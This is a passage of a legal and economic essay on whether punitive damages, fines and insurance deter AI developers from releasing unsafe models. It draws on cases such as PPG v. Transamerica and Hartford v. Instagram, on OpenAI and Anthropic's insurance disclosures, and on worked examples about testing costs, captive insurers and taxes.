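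Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal. According to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), its lawyers had argued before the ruling that a penalty on the scale New Mexico wanted would drive legitimate businesses out of the state and violate several constitutional protections. Meta can invoke the ban on excessive fines because the money goes to the state, whose constitution reserves it for education. Tesla cannot use that defense against a private plaintiff. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reported that legal experts thought Meta had a strong basis for seeking a reduction. Meanwhile, the judgment accrues interest at 15% a year, or about $10 million a day.

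The delay before a penalty may matter as much as the amount. The jury's findings covered statements from 2010 to 2021, and *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) points out that many details of the scandal had surfaced nearly ten years before the penalty. A product can spread around the world in that time. The executives who approve a misleading statement may also have left long before the company pays for it, as Polinsky and Shavell noted about Philip Morris.

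AI developers could face the same problem with counting violations. Suppose a developer publishes one false statement about its safety tests, and two million people in a state read it. With a maximum of $5,000 per violation, the developer could owe $5,000 if the court counts statements or $10 billion if it counts readers. A legislature could prevent this by defining a violation precisely or by setting a maximum for a related series, as Congress did for carmakers. But a maximum of $105 million, though predictable, might deter almost nothing if the company can easily absorb that amount, so the limit would have to be high enough to matter.

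## PPG v. Transamerica: may an insurer pay punitive damages?

Even a developer that can estimate its likely punitive damages may be unable to insure against them. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not let an insurer pay punitive damages for a company's own misconduct. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that a company that owed $1 million in such damages could not recover the money from its insurer indirectly either.

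### The windshield and the refused settlement

In July 1982 George Miller was driving a General Motors truck in Colorado when another vehicle ran into it. The truck jumped a curb and hit a light pole, the windshield popped out, and Miller was thrown through the opening and became quadriplegic. A company called Solaglas had fitted the windshield using silicone, as was its standard practice, although the manufacturer's manual and industry safety standards required urethane.

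Miller sued for compensatory and punitive damages. Solaglas's main insurer, Transamerica, had sold it policies worth $1.5 million in total. Transamerica agreed to defend the suit but warned that the policies did not cover punitive damages. Solaglas won the first trial, but an appeals court reversed the result. Miller then offered to settle for an amount within the policy limits, but Transamerica turned down Solaglas's requests to accept. At the second trial, the jury awarded $5.1 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

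| Who paid | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Transamerica | $1.5 million, plus about $1.28 million in costs and interest | $0 |
| Industrial Indemnity, which insured losses above Transamerica's limit | $3.6 million | $0 |
| PPG, which had since bought Solaglas | $0 | $1 million |

PPG sought the $1 million as damages for Transamerica's failure to settle, not as coverage under its policies. California law requires every liability insurer to accept reasonable settlement offers, and an insurer that breaks this duty owes its customer damages for the resulting loss. PPG argued that a settlement would have prevented the second trial and therefore the punitive award.

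Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for the majority, accepted that the refusal to settle was one cause of the award. But courts also consider public policy when they decide who should be responsible for a loss, and Kennard thought it weighed heavily against PPG. She reasoned that a deliberate wrongdoer should not be able to reduce its liability by blaming somebody else's negligence. If the insurer paid, the wrongdoer would escape punishment and the insurer would pass the expense on to the public. California already prohibited insurers from indemnifying customers for punitive damages, and Kennard thought allowing PPG's claim would have the same effect as indemnification.

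Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, thought it inconceivable that a company would misbehave in the hope that its insurer might later mishandle a settlement. He is surely right, and this weakens the majority's deterrence argument. Mosk also pointed out that PPG would still have suffered from the litigation and from years without its money. He worried more about the insurer's incentives, because an insurer that never has to pay punitive damages can gamble with its customer's money.

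In the worm case, for example, suppose the victims are certain to prove their $10 million of losses and have a one-in-four chance of winning another $30 million in punitive damages. They offer to settle for $12 million, which is within the developer's policy limit. Leaving legal fees aside, the insurer expects to pay only the $10 million in losses after a trial, so it saves $2 million by refusing. The developer and the insurer together expect to lose $17.5 million at trial, so a single company bearing the whole risk would accept the offer.

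The developer could contribute the extra $2 million itself. In an earlier case, *J.B. Aguerre v. American Guarantee* (1997), a California appeals court had held that an insurer need not pay anything extra to settle a punitive claim, but must cooperate if its customer wants to pay the extra amount. The wrongdoer then bears part of the cost even when a case settles. The developer must also find the money quickly, and the insurer has little reason to bargain hard over a risk it doesn't bear.

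Schlichter and Fountain (1999), in *New Math*, took the ruling to mean that plaintiffs could no longer use the threat of punitive damages to push insurers into settling. Emmaneel (2000), in *Insurance Law*, criticised it for letting insurers escape the consequences of their own wrongdoing. The majority did leave customers one remedy, which is to seek punitive damages against an insurer whose own conduct is malicious, fraudulent or oppressive.

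It was also odd to punish PPG, since it had bought Solaglas's stock several years after the wrongdoing. An appeals court had answered that PPG could not take over Solaglas's insurance rights without its liabilities. A technology company that buys an AI start-up could likewise face punitive damages for wrongdoing that predates the purchase.

### The California statutes

Section 533 of the California Insurance Code frees an insurer from paying for losses that its customer causes by a "wilful act". This applies to both compensatory and punitive damages, and the parties cannot contract around it. But the section preserves cover for negligence, and California courts have generally allowed cover for recklessness too.

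The rule against insuring punitive damages therefore covers more conduct than section 533. A developer that consciously disregards a danger, without wanting anyone hurt, may be able to insure the compensation it owes but not the punitive damages. In the worm case, its insurer could pay the $10 million but not the $30 million.

Section 533.5 bars insurance for fines and penalties in suits that public prosecutors bring under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and it removes the insurer's duty to defend those suits. If the state's attorney general sued a developer over false safety claims, as New Mexico sued Meta over its statements to users, the developer would have to pay any such penalty itself.

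Section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. Lawyers often cite it together with section 533, but California courts have held that section 1668 does not apply to liability insurance.

### Two drunk drivers

Judges in other states disagree about whether insurers may pay punitive damages, and both sides still rely on 1960s cases about drunk driving.

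The leading case against letting insurance cover punitive damages is the Fifth Circuit's *Northwestern National Casualty Company v. McNulty* (1962). Walter Smith, a Virginian driving drunk in Florida at 80 miles an hour or more, hit Edward McNulty's car from behind and left him with permanent brain damage. Smith drove on until he ran out of gas twelve miles away. A jury awarded McNulty $37,500 in compensatory damages and $20,000 in punitive damages, and he tried to collect from Smith's insurer up to the policy limit of $50,000.

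Judge Wisdom held that the insurer could not pay the punitive part, even under a policy that expressly covered it. He noted that nobody may insure against a criminal fine, and he saw punitive damages as a civil version of that punishment. He wrote that a driver who could insure against them "gains a freedom of misconduct". Other drivers would pay through their premiums, so society would be "punishing itself" for what Smith did. Wisdom did not object to insuring compensatory damages, because their main purpose is to relieve an innocent victim of the loss.

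He also saw practical problems. Juries may hear about a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, but they are not supposed to hear about its insurance. An insurer's interests can also conflict with its customer's. Smith's insurer had refused to settle for $35,000 and then admitted liability for compensation at trial, without telling him that it would not pay punitive damages. The court was "shocked" by that silence but still would not make the insurer pay.

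Judge Walter Gewin agreed with the result but doubted that the rule would make anyone drive better. Criminal penalties had not stopped drivers like Smith, and insurers helped teach people to avoid accidents. He would have based the bar on how the defendant behaved, not on what a court called the damages.

Two years later, in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters Ins. Co.* (1964), the Tennessee Supreme Court used Gewin's doubts to reach the opposite conclusion. Norman Crutchfield, also drunk, had injured a girl, Frances Lazenby. The judgment against him was about $4,000, and his insurer refused to pay the $1,087 of it that was punitive damages.

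The court ordered the insurer to pay. Like Gewin, the judges thought it speculative that a ban would deter drunk drivers. They also thought an ordinary customer would expect a promise to pay "all sums" owed as damages to include punitive damages. They were reluctant to cancel part of a private contract without a clear public benefit. The line between ordinary negligence and conduct that deserves punishment was often thin. Justice White added that two juries could hear the same facts and only one might award punitive damages, so under a ban a driver's cover would depend on which jury he got.

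Neither case is a very good guide to AI developers. Crutchfield probably never read his policy, whereas a large developer employs brokers and lawyers to negotiate its own, so the argument from a customer's expectations is weaker. The Tennessee judges' doubts about deterrence are also less persuasive for a company, because a drunk driver is unlikely to think about insurance before driving, while a company planning a release can compare an uninsured loss with the price of more testing. Their point about the unpredictability of juries is stronger for a developer, since a punitive award could run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

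### Where the states stand

About half the states, including Tennessee, Delaware and Arkansas, allow insurance for punitive damages even when the insured is personally at fault. Between fifteen and twenty forbid it, including California, New York, Florida, Illinois and Colorado. The rest have no clear rule, or little need for one because they rarely allow punitive damages.

Lawyers' surveys of which states allow cover differ by several states, partly because many of the rules are not a simple yes or no. Montana allows cover only if the policy expressly includes it, according to the IADC's *Insurability of Punitive Damage Awards*. The Texas Supreme Court allowed cover under an employer's policy in *Fairfield v. Stephens Martin Paving* (2008) but did not adopt one rule for all insurance. The rules also change. No Virginia court had decided whether insurance could cover punitive damages when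 Wisdom ruled on Smith's policy, so he had to guess, and he guessed that Virginia law would forbid it. Virginia's legislature later allowed insurance for punitive damages in injury cases unless the insured acted intentionally.

PropertyCasualty360's *Insurability of Punitive Damages* (2013) also describes a middle position, which permits cover when the insured is only vicariously liable, that is, liable for what somebody else did. The usual example is an employer whose employee misbehaves. Wisdom accepted this exception in *McNulty* because an employer that took no part in the wrong does not escape punishment for its own conduct when the insurer pays. Florida follows the same rule.

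The exception would help a developer in a state that makes employers pay punitive damages for any employee's misconduct. If a junior engineer secretly deleted a failed safety test, the developer could insure against the resulting award. The exception would help much less in California, because a company there owes punitive damages only if somebody senior was to blame, in which case it is not an innocent employer.

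### Ways round the bar

A policy can include a clause choosing whichever law is most favourable to coverage. The insurer agrees to pay punitive damages where the law permits insurance for them, and to treat them as insurable if any of several listed places allows it. These might include the states where the developer has its headquarters, where it is incorporated, where the insurer is based, and where the harm occurred. A developer based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware could then rely on Delaware law.

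This works if the insurer is willing to pay. If it refuses, the developer has to ask a court to enforce the clause, and the court can decline. California courts usually apply the law chosen in a contract, but not when that law conflicts with a fundamental California policy and California has a materially greater interest in the dispute. *PPG* gives an insurer good support for arguing that there is such a conflict. Few courts have ruled on these clauses, so a developer can't be sure that a court would enforce one.

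Delaware law is attractive to policyholders because the state's supreme court held in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986) that public policy does not forbid insurance for punitive damages. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the same court applied Delaware law to a policy covering the directors and officers of Dole, a fruit company incorporated in Delaware but headquartered in California. The insurer wanted California law, including section 533, to apply because a court had found that Dole's chief executive committed fraud. The Delaware court held that Delaware had the stronger interest in how its corporations protect their directors, and that its public policy did not prohibit the coverage.

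That reasoning may not extend to insurance for injuries to the public, because Delaware insurance law does not automatically apply to a company incorporated there. Meta is also a Delaware corporation, but when it and its insurers disputed its general liability policies in a Delaware court, both sides accepted that California law governed, as Meta had insisted.

Large companies can also buy a "punitive wrap", a second policy from an insurer in Bermuda or another offshore centre. The wrap pays any punitive damages that the company's American policy would cover if the law allowed it. The company and its broker arrange the purchase offshore to avoid American insurance regulators. The contract usually applies foreign law and sends disputes to private arbitration, often in London or Bermuda.

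A public policy bar is only a court's refusal to enforce a contract, so it has little effect on an agreement that nobody brings before an American judge. American courts have said very little about wraps for the same reason. The company relies on the offshore insurer to pay, and on the arbitrators if it won't. A wrap is probably the most dependable way around *PPG* for a company that can afford one, so California's ban is rather less strict for big developers than for small ones.

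### What happens when cases settle

Most cases settle, and a settlement need not include any punitive damages. For *Transforming Punishment into Compensation* (1998), Tom Baker interviewed lawyers who handle injury claims. Broadly, he found that they treated the threat of punitive damages as a reason to pay more in compensation. A defendant afraid of an uninsured award presses its insurer to settle. The plaintiff's lawyer wants the insurance money because it is easier to collect than the defendant's own. Both sides prefer to call the whole payment compensation, and that label is hard to disprove because pain and suffering has no market price.

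*PPG* makes this harder in California, where an insurer can refuse to pay extra for the punitive claim. The insurer still faces pressure to settle, because it can owe compensatory damages above its policy limit if it unreasonably rejects a settlement offer. If a jury might award $20 million in compensation under a $10 million policy, the insurer has a strong reason to settle for $10 million, and the settlement also ends the punitive claim. The ban therefore has the most effect when the compensatory damages are small and the threatened punitive damages are large.

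Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argued for allowing insurance for punitive damages in *Revisiting the Noninsurable Costs of Accidents* (2005). She distinguished punitive damages meant as retribution from those that make a defendant pay for harm it would otherwise get away with. The second kind resembles compensation owed to society, and she saw much less reason to forbid insurance for it. Her argument fits the Polinsky and Shavell formula better than it fits California law, which allows punitive damages only for despicable conduct or fraud. Whether insurance would weaken deterrence depends largely on how insurers price it.

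### Meta's insurers and deliberate design

A developer can lose insurance cover for its legal defense as well as for punitive damages. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (February 2026), Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defense against thousands of suits over harm to young people. About 3,400 complaints came from individuals and 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and 43 states had also sued. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta designed its platforms to be addictive and deliberately aimed them at minors.

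The policies covered injuries from an "occurrence", which both sides agreed meant an accident. Under California law an insurer has to defend a suit if there is any possibility that the policy covers it, a test customers normally pass easily. Meta argued that every group of plaintiffs accused it of some form of negligence, and that this was enough to require a defence even though they also accused it of intentional wrongdoing. It also argued that it never intended anyone to become addicted or depressed.

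Rennie held that the question was whether Meta intended the acts that allegedly caused the harm, not whether it intended the harm. According to the complaints, Meta chose features to maximise engagement, which is a deliberate act. He contrasted this with accidents such as a misprint in an advertisement or a contractor's chainsaw slipping. Calling Meta's choices negligent did not make them accidental. Nor did alleging that Meta "should have known" about the danger, since that meant only that the harm was a foreseeable result of deliberate acts.

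Deliberate conduct can still lead to an accident if an independent and unforeseen event causes the damage. Meta argued that its users' harmful posts were such an event. Rennie disagreed, because Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver engaging content that other people made. He relied on a case about an opioid distributor. The distributor had blamed doctors, pharmacists and users for addiction, but a federal appeals court found their behaviour entirely foreseeable.

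After a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in March 2026, the company asked Rennie to reconsider, arguing that the verdict proved a jury could regard its conduct as accidental. Rennie refused in May, in his *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument*, because a company can be negligent without having had an accident in the insurance sense. He had considered only what the complaints alleged, so Meta could still show in the injury cases that the allegations were false. He also had not decided whether the insurers must pay any damages Meta ends up owing, although an insurer with no duty to defend a claim will rarely have to pay damages on it.

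Salimbene and Fliegel (2026) wrote in *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* that more than 20 insurers could avoid defence costs if the ruling stands. Malone and O'Neill (2026) called the ruling potentially troubling for policyholders in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. A commentator quoted by Carrier Management (2026) accused Delaware's courts of "hollowing out" the duty to defend.

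Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, and the appeal appears to be still pending (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling*, 2026). Google may get a different answer to a similar question, because another Delaware decision lets it argue for its own coverage in California (Law360, *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*). The injury suits continue, and two teenagers are taking Meta and Snap to trial in Los Angeles (Novak Jones, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction Claims*, 2026).

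The critics have a point, because companies choose nearly every feature of their products. Solaglas chose silicone, yet its insurers paid all $5.1 million of the compensation, apparently without disputing that the crash was an accident. One way to reconcile the cases is that Solaglas's windshield didn't work as the company intended, while Meta's features allegedly did.

The same distinction could divide AI cases. If a medical chatbot malfunctions and gives a patient the wrong dose, that looks more like an accident. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking because its developer trained it to hold people's attention looks more like Instagram. *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the theory of liability in the Meta suits is spreading to other companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with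 ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", which is close to the language that led to Meta losing its insurers' defence.

The worm case is harder to classify because the developer chose to release the model, but a criminal wrote the worm. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that an employee's sexual assault of a child could be an accident from the perspective of the employer that negligently hired him. But in 2025, a federal court applying California law found no accident when victims of a mass shooting sued a maker of gun accessories over its marketing. That decision was under appeal when Rennie relied on it. A memo in which executives discussed the danger of misuse would make it hard for the developer to call the worm unforeseen.

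The same memo would be the victims' best evidence for punitive damages. But if they build their whole complaint around it, the developer's insurer may refuse to pay anything, including the victims' $10 million of losses. If the developer can't pay from its own funds, the victims' lawyer may do better to plead an honest mistake alongside the deliberate choice, provided the facts support one.

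## OpenAI's insurance: does an insured penalty still deter?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, citing people familiar with the policy (Criddle and Harris, 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). According to a summary by Insurance Journal (2025), another person said the real amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe. The company was then being sued by authors and The New York Times over copyright, and by the Raine family over their son's death.

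Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at OpenAI's insurance broker, Aon, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build AI models. He called the problem "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Only a few of a million insured drivers will crash on any given day, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses, which would all file claims at once. Insurers also feared "nuclear verdicts", unprecedented damage awards against young technology firms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

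Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already faced a claim that its insurance would not fully cover. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to authors who accused it of pirating about half a million books. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. The payment settled a copyright case and was not punitive damages, but it was more than seven times the punitive award against Tesla.

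Anthropic disclosed more about its insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and that cover for the company's directors and officers was becoming more expensive. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports the filing's warning that existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. According to Anthropic, even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

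Lawyers put many warnings in these documents to keep investors from complaining later, so this one doesn't prove that Anthropic's cover is unusually thin. But it is consistent with what Aon said a year earlier. OpenAI's position is harder to check because it filed its papers confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported.

Nothing public shows whether any developer's policy covers punitive damages. After *PPG*, a developer in California would probably have to buy that coverage offshore. The largest developers may not need it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion. A $200 million award would take 0.15% of the money on hand, or about 26 hours of revenue. A start-up with $50 million in the bank would need insurance to survive the same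 award.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure other people or damage their property. Many insurers use standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury. The third is for policies that cover products.

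Each insurer decides whether to add generative AI exclusions to its policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of these exclusions in force in August. Admitted insurers, the ones that state regulators license, offered no replacement cover. By September the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that similar exclusions were spreading through professional liability insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services.

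Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report warning that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new, explicit AI exclusions too. Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot how much weight a scaffold can hold, doesn't check the answer, and the scaffold collapses and injures people. The insurer will argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI, while the contractor will argue that they arose out of its own failure to check, which is the ordinary negligence it bought insurance to cover.

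*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal". CSIS would like insurers to set standards for safe use and then sell cover to businesses that meet them. The paper cites a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, which found that generative AI failed three of the nine criteria insurers use to decide whether they can insure a new risk, and strained five more.

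When insurers withdraw coverage, a developer with enough money to pay a penalty has to pay it itself, so it has a strong reason to avoid it. Victims of smaller companies lose the most, because without insurance those companies may have no money to pay them.

### When an insured developer still takes care

People tend to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss, which insurers call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it with a risk-rated premium, which rises and falls with how carefully the customer behaves. This works only if the discount for being careful is large enough.

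Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of owing a $200 million punitive award, and the law where it operates lets insurers cover the award. Testing its models more thoroughly would cost $6 million a year and cut the chance to 5%. The expected penalty would fall from $20 million to $10 million a year, so the tests would be worth buying. The table leaves out the insurer's overheads and profit.

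| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost without the tests | Expected yearly cost with the tests | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, flat premium | $20 million | $26 million | No |
| Full insurance, premium falls by $10 million | $20 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, premium falls by $5 million | $20 million | $21 million | No |
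| Developer pays the first $50 million, and the insurer passes on half of its own saving | $20 million | $19.75 million | Yes |

A fully insured developer never pays the award, so it compares the cost of the tests only with the discount on its premium. If the tests cost $6 million, it will run them only if the discount is larger than that. An insurer might offer only $5 million because it can't tell whether the tests are any good, or because it doubts that they halve the risk. The developer then skips tests that would have saved the two companies a combined $4 million.

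The last row of the table adds a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurance begins. Let *s* be the share of the award that the developer pays itself, and *r* the share of the insurer's expected saving that comes back as a lower premium. The tests then save the developer $10 million × [*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)], and it will buy them if

*s* + *r*(1 − *s*) > 0.6.

With a flat premium, *r* is zero, and the developer would have to pay more than 60% of the award, or $120 million, for the tests to be worthwhile. If the insurer passes on half of its saving, a deductible of just over $40 million is enough. An insurer that is bad at judging safety can therefore still preserve deterrence by making its customer bear a fairly large part of the loss.

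An insurer can also raise the premium after an award. If an insurer with a flat premium would recover more than $120 million from the developer this way over the following years, the tests would again be worth their price, ignoring interest. But the developer might switch insurers, and the executives who skip the tests may not care much about premiums several years away.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, argues that the moral hazard insurance creates depends mainly on the amount of cover. If OpenAI has $300 million of cover, it would have to pay $1.7 billion of a $2 billion liability itself. Cutting the annual chance of that loss from 10% to 5% would save it an expected $85 million a year, even if its premium stayed the same. Because insurance is as scarce as Aon described, developers still have strong reasons to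 prevent their largest losses, at least up to the amount they can pay.

Testing may also cost a developer much more than $6 million, because it can delay a release. Anthropic says in its filing that it may hold back a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. The company takes in about $183 million a day. If a week's delay cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose almost $13 million, more than the $10 million the tests save in the example. Revenue isn't profit, and the company would also want to avoid compensatory damages and harm to its reputation. Still, a $200 million penalty might not persuade a developer of that size to wait a week, whether or not it has insurance.

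### Paying through a captive

OpenAI has considered "self-insurance", which would mean setting aside investors' money to pay its own claims. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI also discussed creating a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

Suppose OpenAI's captive charges it a flat $20 million a year and promises to pay the $200 million award. Because OpenAI owns the captive, it still has a financial reason to run the tests, even though it looks fully insured and the table suggests that it will skip them. If the tests prevent an award, the captive keeps its $200 million, which ultimately belongs to OpenAI's shareholders. For the group as a whole, the tests still cost $6 million and save $10 million.

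The penalty therefore still deters, as long as the people who decide on testing care about the whole group's money and not only their own division's budget. A captive insurer can help by charging the product team a higher premium for a riskier model, so that the team sees some of the cost before release, when it can still reduce the risk.

A captive also has cash ready when a claim arrives, and it can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. Reinsurance does move part of the loss outside the group, so the effect on deterrence again depends on whether the reinsurer rewards testing. The captive does not protect its owner from a judgment larger than its funds. If it holds $300 million and OpenAI owes $1 billion, OpenAI still has to find the other $700 million.

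Judge Wisdom's objection that insurance lets a wrongdoer escape punishment has little force when a captive insurer keeps the whole risk, because the wrongdoer is paying itself. For a similar reason, American tax law generally does not let a parent company deduct premiums it pays to a captive that insures nobody else. The weakness of a captive is that nobody outside the company checks its prices, so a parent that underestimates the risk of its models can have the captive set premiums too low. Trout would not let frontier developers use "pure captives", which insure only their owners, to meet any insurance requirement.

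### The taxpayer's share

Even an uninsured developer may not bear the whole penalty. American businesses can deduct ordinary and necessary expenses from taxable income, and in Revenue Ruling 80-211 (1980) the Internal Revenue Service accepted that these include punitive damages arising from the ordinary conduct of a business. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so deducting a $200 million award saves a company $42 million in tax and reduces the award's net cost to $158 million. A company without taxable profits must carry the loss forward and wait for the benefit.

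Fines are treated differently because section 162(f) of the tax code generally bars a company from deducting money it pays to a government, or at a government's direction, over a violation of law. The main exceptions are for restitution and the cost of coming into compliance. If both judgments stood, Tesla could probably deduct its $200 million, but Meta probably could not deduct its civil penalty in New Mexico. Congress has also limited deductions in a few kinds of private suit. For example, a company with a criminal antitrust conviction can't deduct two thirds of the triple damages it pays over the same violation.

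In the example, the tax deduction for the penalty does not weaken deterrence, because the developer can also deduct the cost of testing. After tax, the tests cost $4.74 million and reduce the expected penalty by $7.9 million. Both figures are 21% lower than before tax, so the developer still saves money by testing.

If the $200 million were a fine, the developer could deduct the cost of the tests but not the penalty. It would then spend up to about $12.7 million before tax to avoid $10 million in expected fines. That is too much if the fine already equals the harm divided by the chance of being caught, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. If the fine is too low, as a capped penalty may well be, denying the deduction helps correct it.

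The tax deduction for punitive damages undermines retribution more than deterrence. In *Taxing Punitive Damages* (2010), Gregg Polsky and Dan Markel argued that jurors choose the amount they think the defendant deserves to pay, without knowing that the deduction will reduce it. President Obama had proposed ending the deduction, but Polsky and Markel thought companies would get around such a rule by settling before trial and calling the whole payment compensation, which would still be deductible. They wanted states to let jurors hear about the deduction instead. A jury that wanted a company to lose $200 million would then award about $253 million, which would cost the company $200 million after a 21% tax saving. Companies couldn't defeat this approach by relabelling the money in a settlement, because plaintiffs could demand more by threatening a larger verdict.

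Their reasoning about settlements is persuasive, and it fits what Tom Baker heard from injury lawyers. But the larger award has drawbacks. The extra $53 million goes to the plaintiff, and it makes the award look more excessive to a reviewing court. In the Tesla case, it would have raised the ratio of punitive damages to Tesla's share of the compensation from 4.7 to almost 6. Jurors might also have roughly allowed for tax already, or have picked a number with no exact punishment in mind. The mock jury experiments suggest that many jurors couldn't say why they chose $200 million and not $253 million.

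### Do insurers police their clients?

An insurer can offer the right discount only if it knows how much safer the tests make a model. Some scholars think insurers are good at finding this out. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers assess risks and monitor behaviour much as a government regulator does. Trout lists examples of insurers auditing their customers, enforcing private safety codes, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Examples supporting their doubts include insurers that charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

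Police departments are one of the better examples of insurers successfully regulating the conduct of those they insure. John Rappaport found in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017) that insurers reviewed departments' rules on the use of force, trained officers, and sometimes threatened to withdraw coverage. A few small towns closed their police departments after losing insurance. The threat works because a small town can't risk paying a large judgment itself. Anthropic, with $131 billion, can afford to ignore an insurer it finds too intrusive.

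Evidence from large corporations is less encouraging. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company over its leaders' conduct. They interviewed people throughout the insurance industry, including underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price. Insurers tried to charge riskier companies more, and underwriters asked about a company's culture and the character of its managers. But once insurers had sold a policy, they did almost nothing to monitor the company or help it prevent losses.

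Baker and Griffith blamed this partly on who buys the insurance. Executives choose the policy, and they want protection for themselves and steadier earnings, not an outsider telling them how to run the company. An insurer that insisted on close supervision would lose the sale. The same could easily happen with AI, since the executives who want to release a model quickly may also decide how much an insurer gets to see. Baker and Griffith proposed that companies publish their premiums and policy limits, so that investors could see how risky insurers thought each company was. If AI developers did this, a lower premium after new safety tests would give the public some evidence that the tests work.

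Cyber insurance is a closer technical comparison. An essay on the website of LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurers struggled to make their clients safer because they had little reliable data on attacks and little proof of which defences worked. EconoFact adds that assessing the risk can require intrusive access to a client's internal systems. AI developers guard their models closely, and may change or replace a model within months of an insurer examining it. Semafor is more hopeful, noting that cyber insurers eventually adapted by raising prices, narrowing their cover and building better risk models. But higher prices and narrower cover mostly protect the insurer, and only the better risk models would help it reward careful clients.

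Cyber insurers may also have made some important information harder to find. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that insurers often send a client to a lawyer after an attack, and the lawyer may tell investigators not to write a report in case a plaintiff later obtains it. AI insurers would have a similar motive. In the worm case, an insurer could reduce its expected payments by persuading the developer to fix the danger or, at much lower cost, by persuading the executives not to write their memo about it.

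Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so it can reduce harm only if companies were already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts more than make up for the hazard. Companies may take too little care because they can't pay a large judgment, expect a government bailout, are overconfident, or are racing a competitor. Trout finds several of these problems among frontier AI developers. He thinks insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. When a product hurts its buyers, the company already has a reason to fix it, because it may lose customers.

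By that reasoning, an insurer can contribute more in the worm case than in a case about a chatbot that annoys its subscribers. But Trout does not expect the market to produce a suitable insurer on its own. He wants a specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it insures, to cover a few developers for catastrophes, and he thinks a government would have to require the insurance. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), might benefit from more demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. His conclusion that the present market falls short is easier to trust, because an insurance start-up has little to gain from it.

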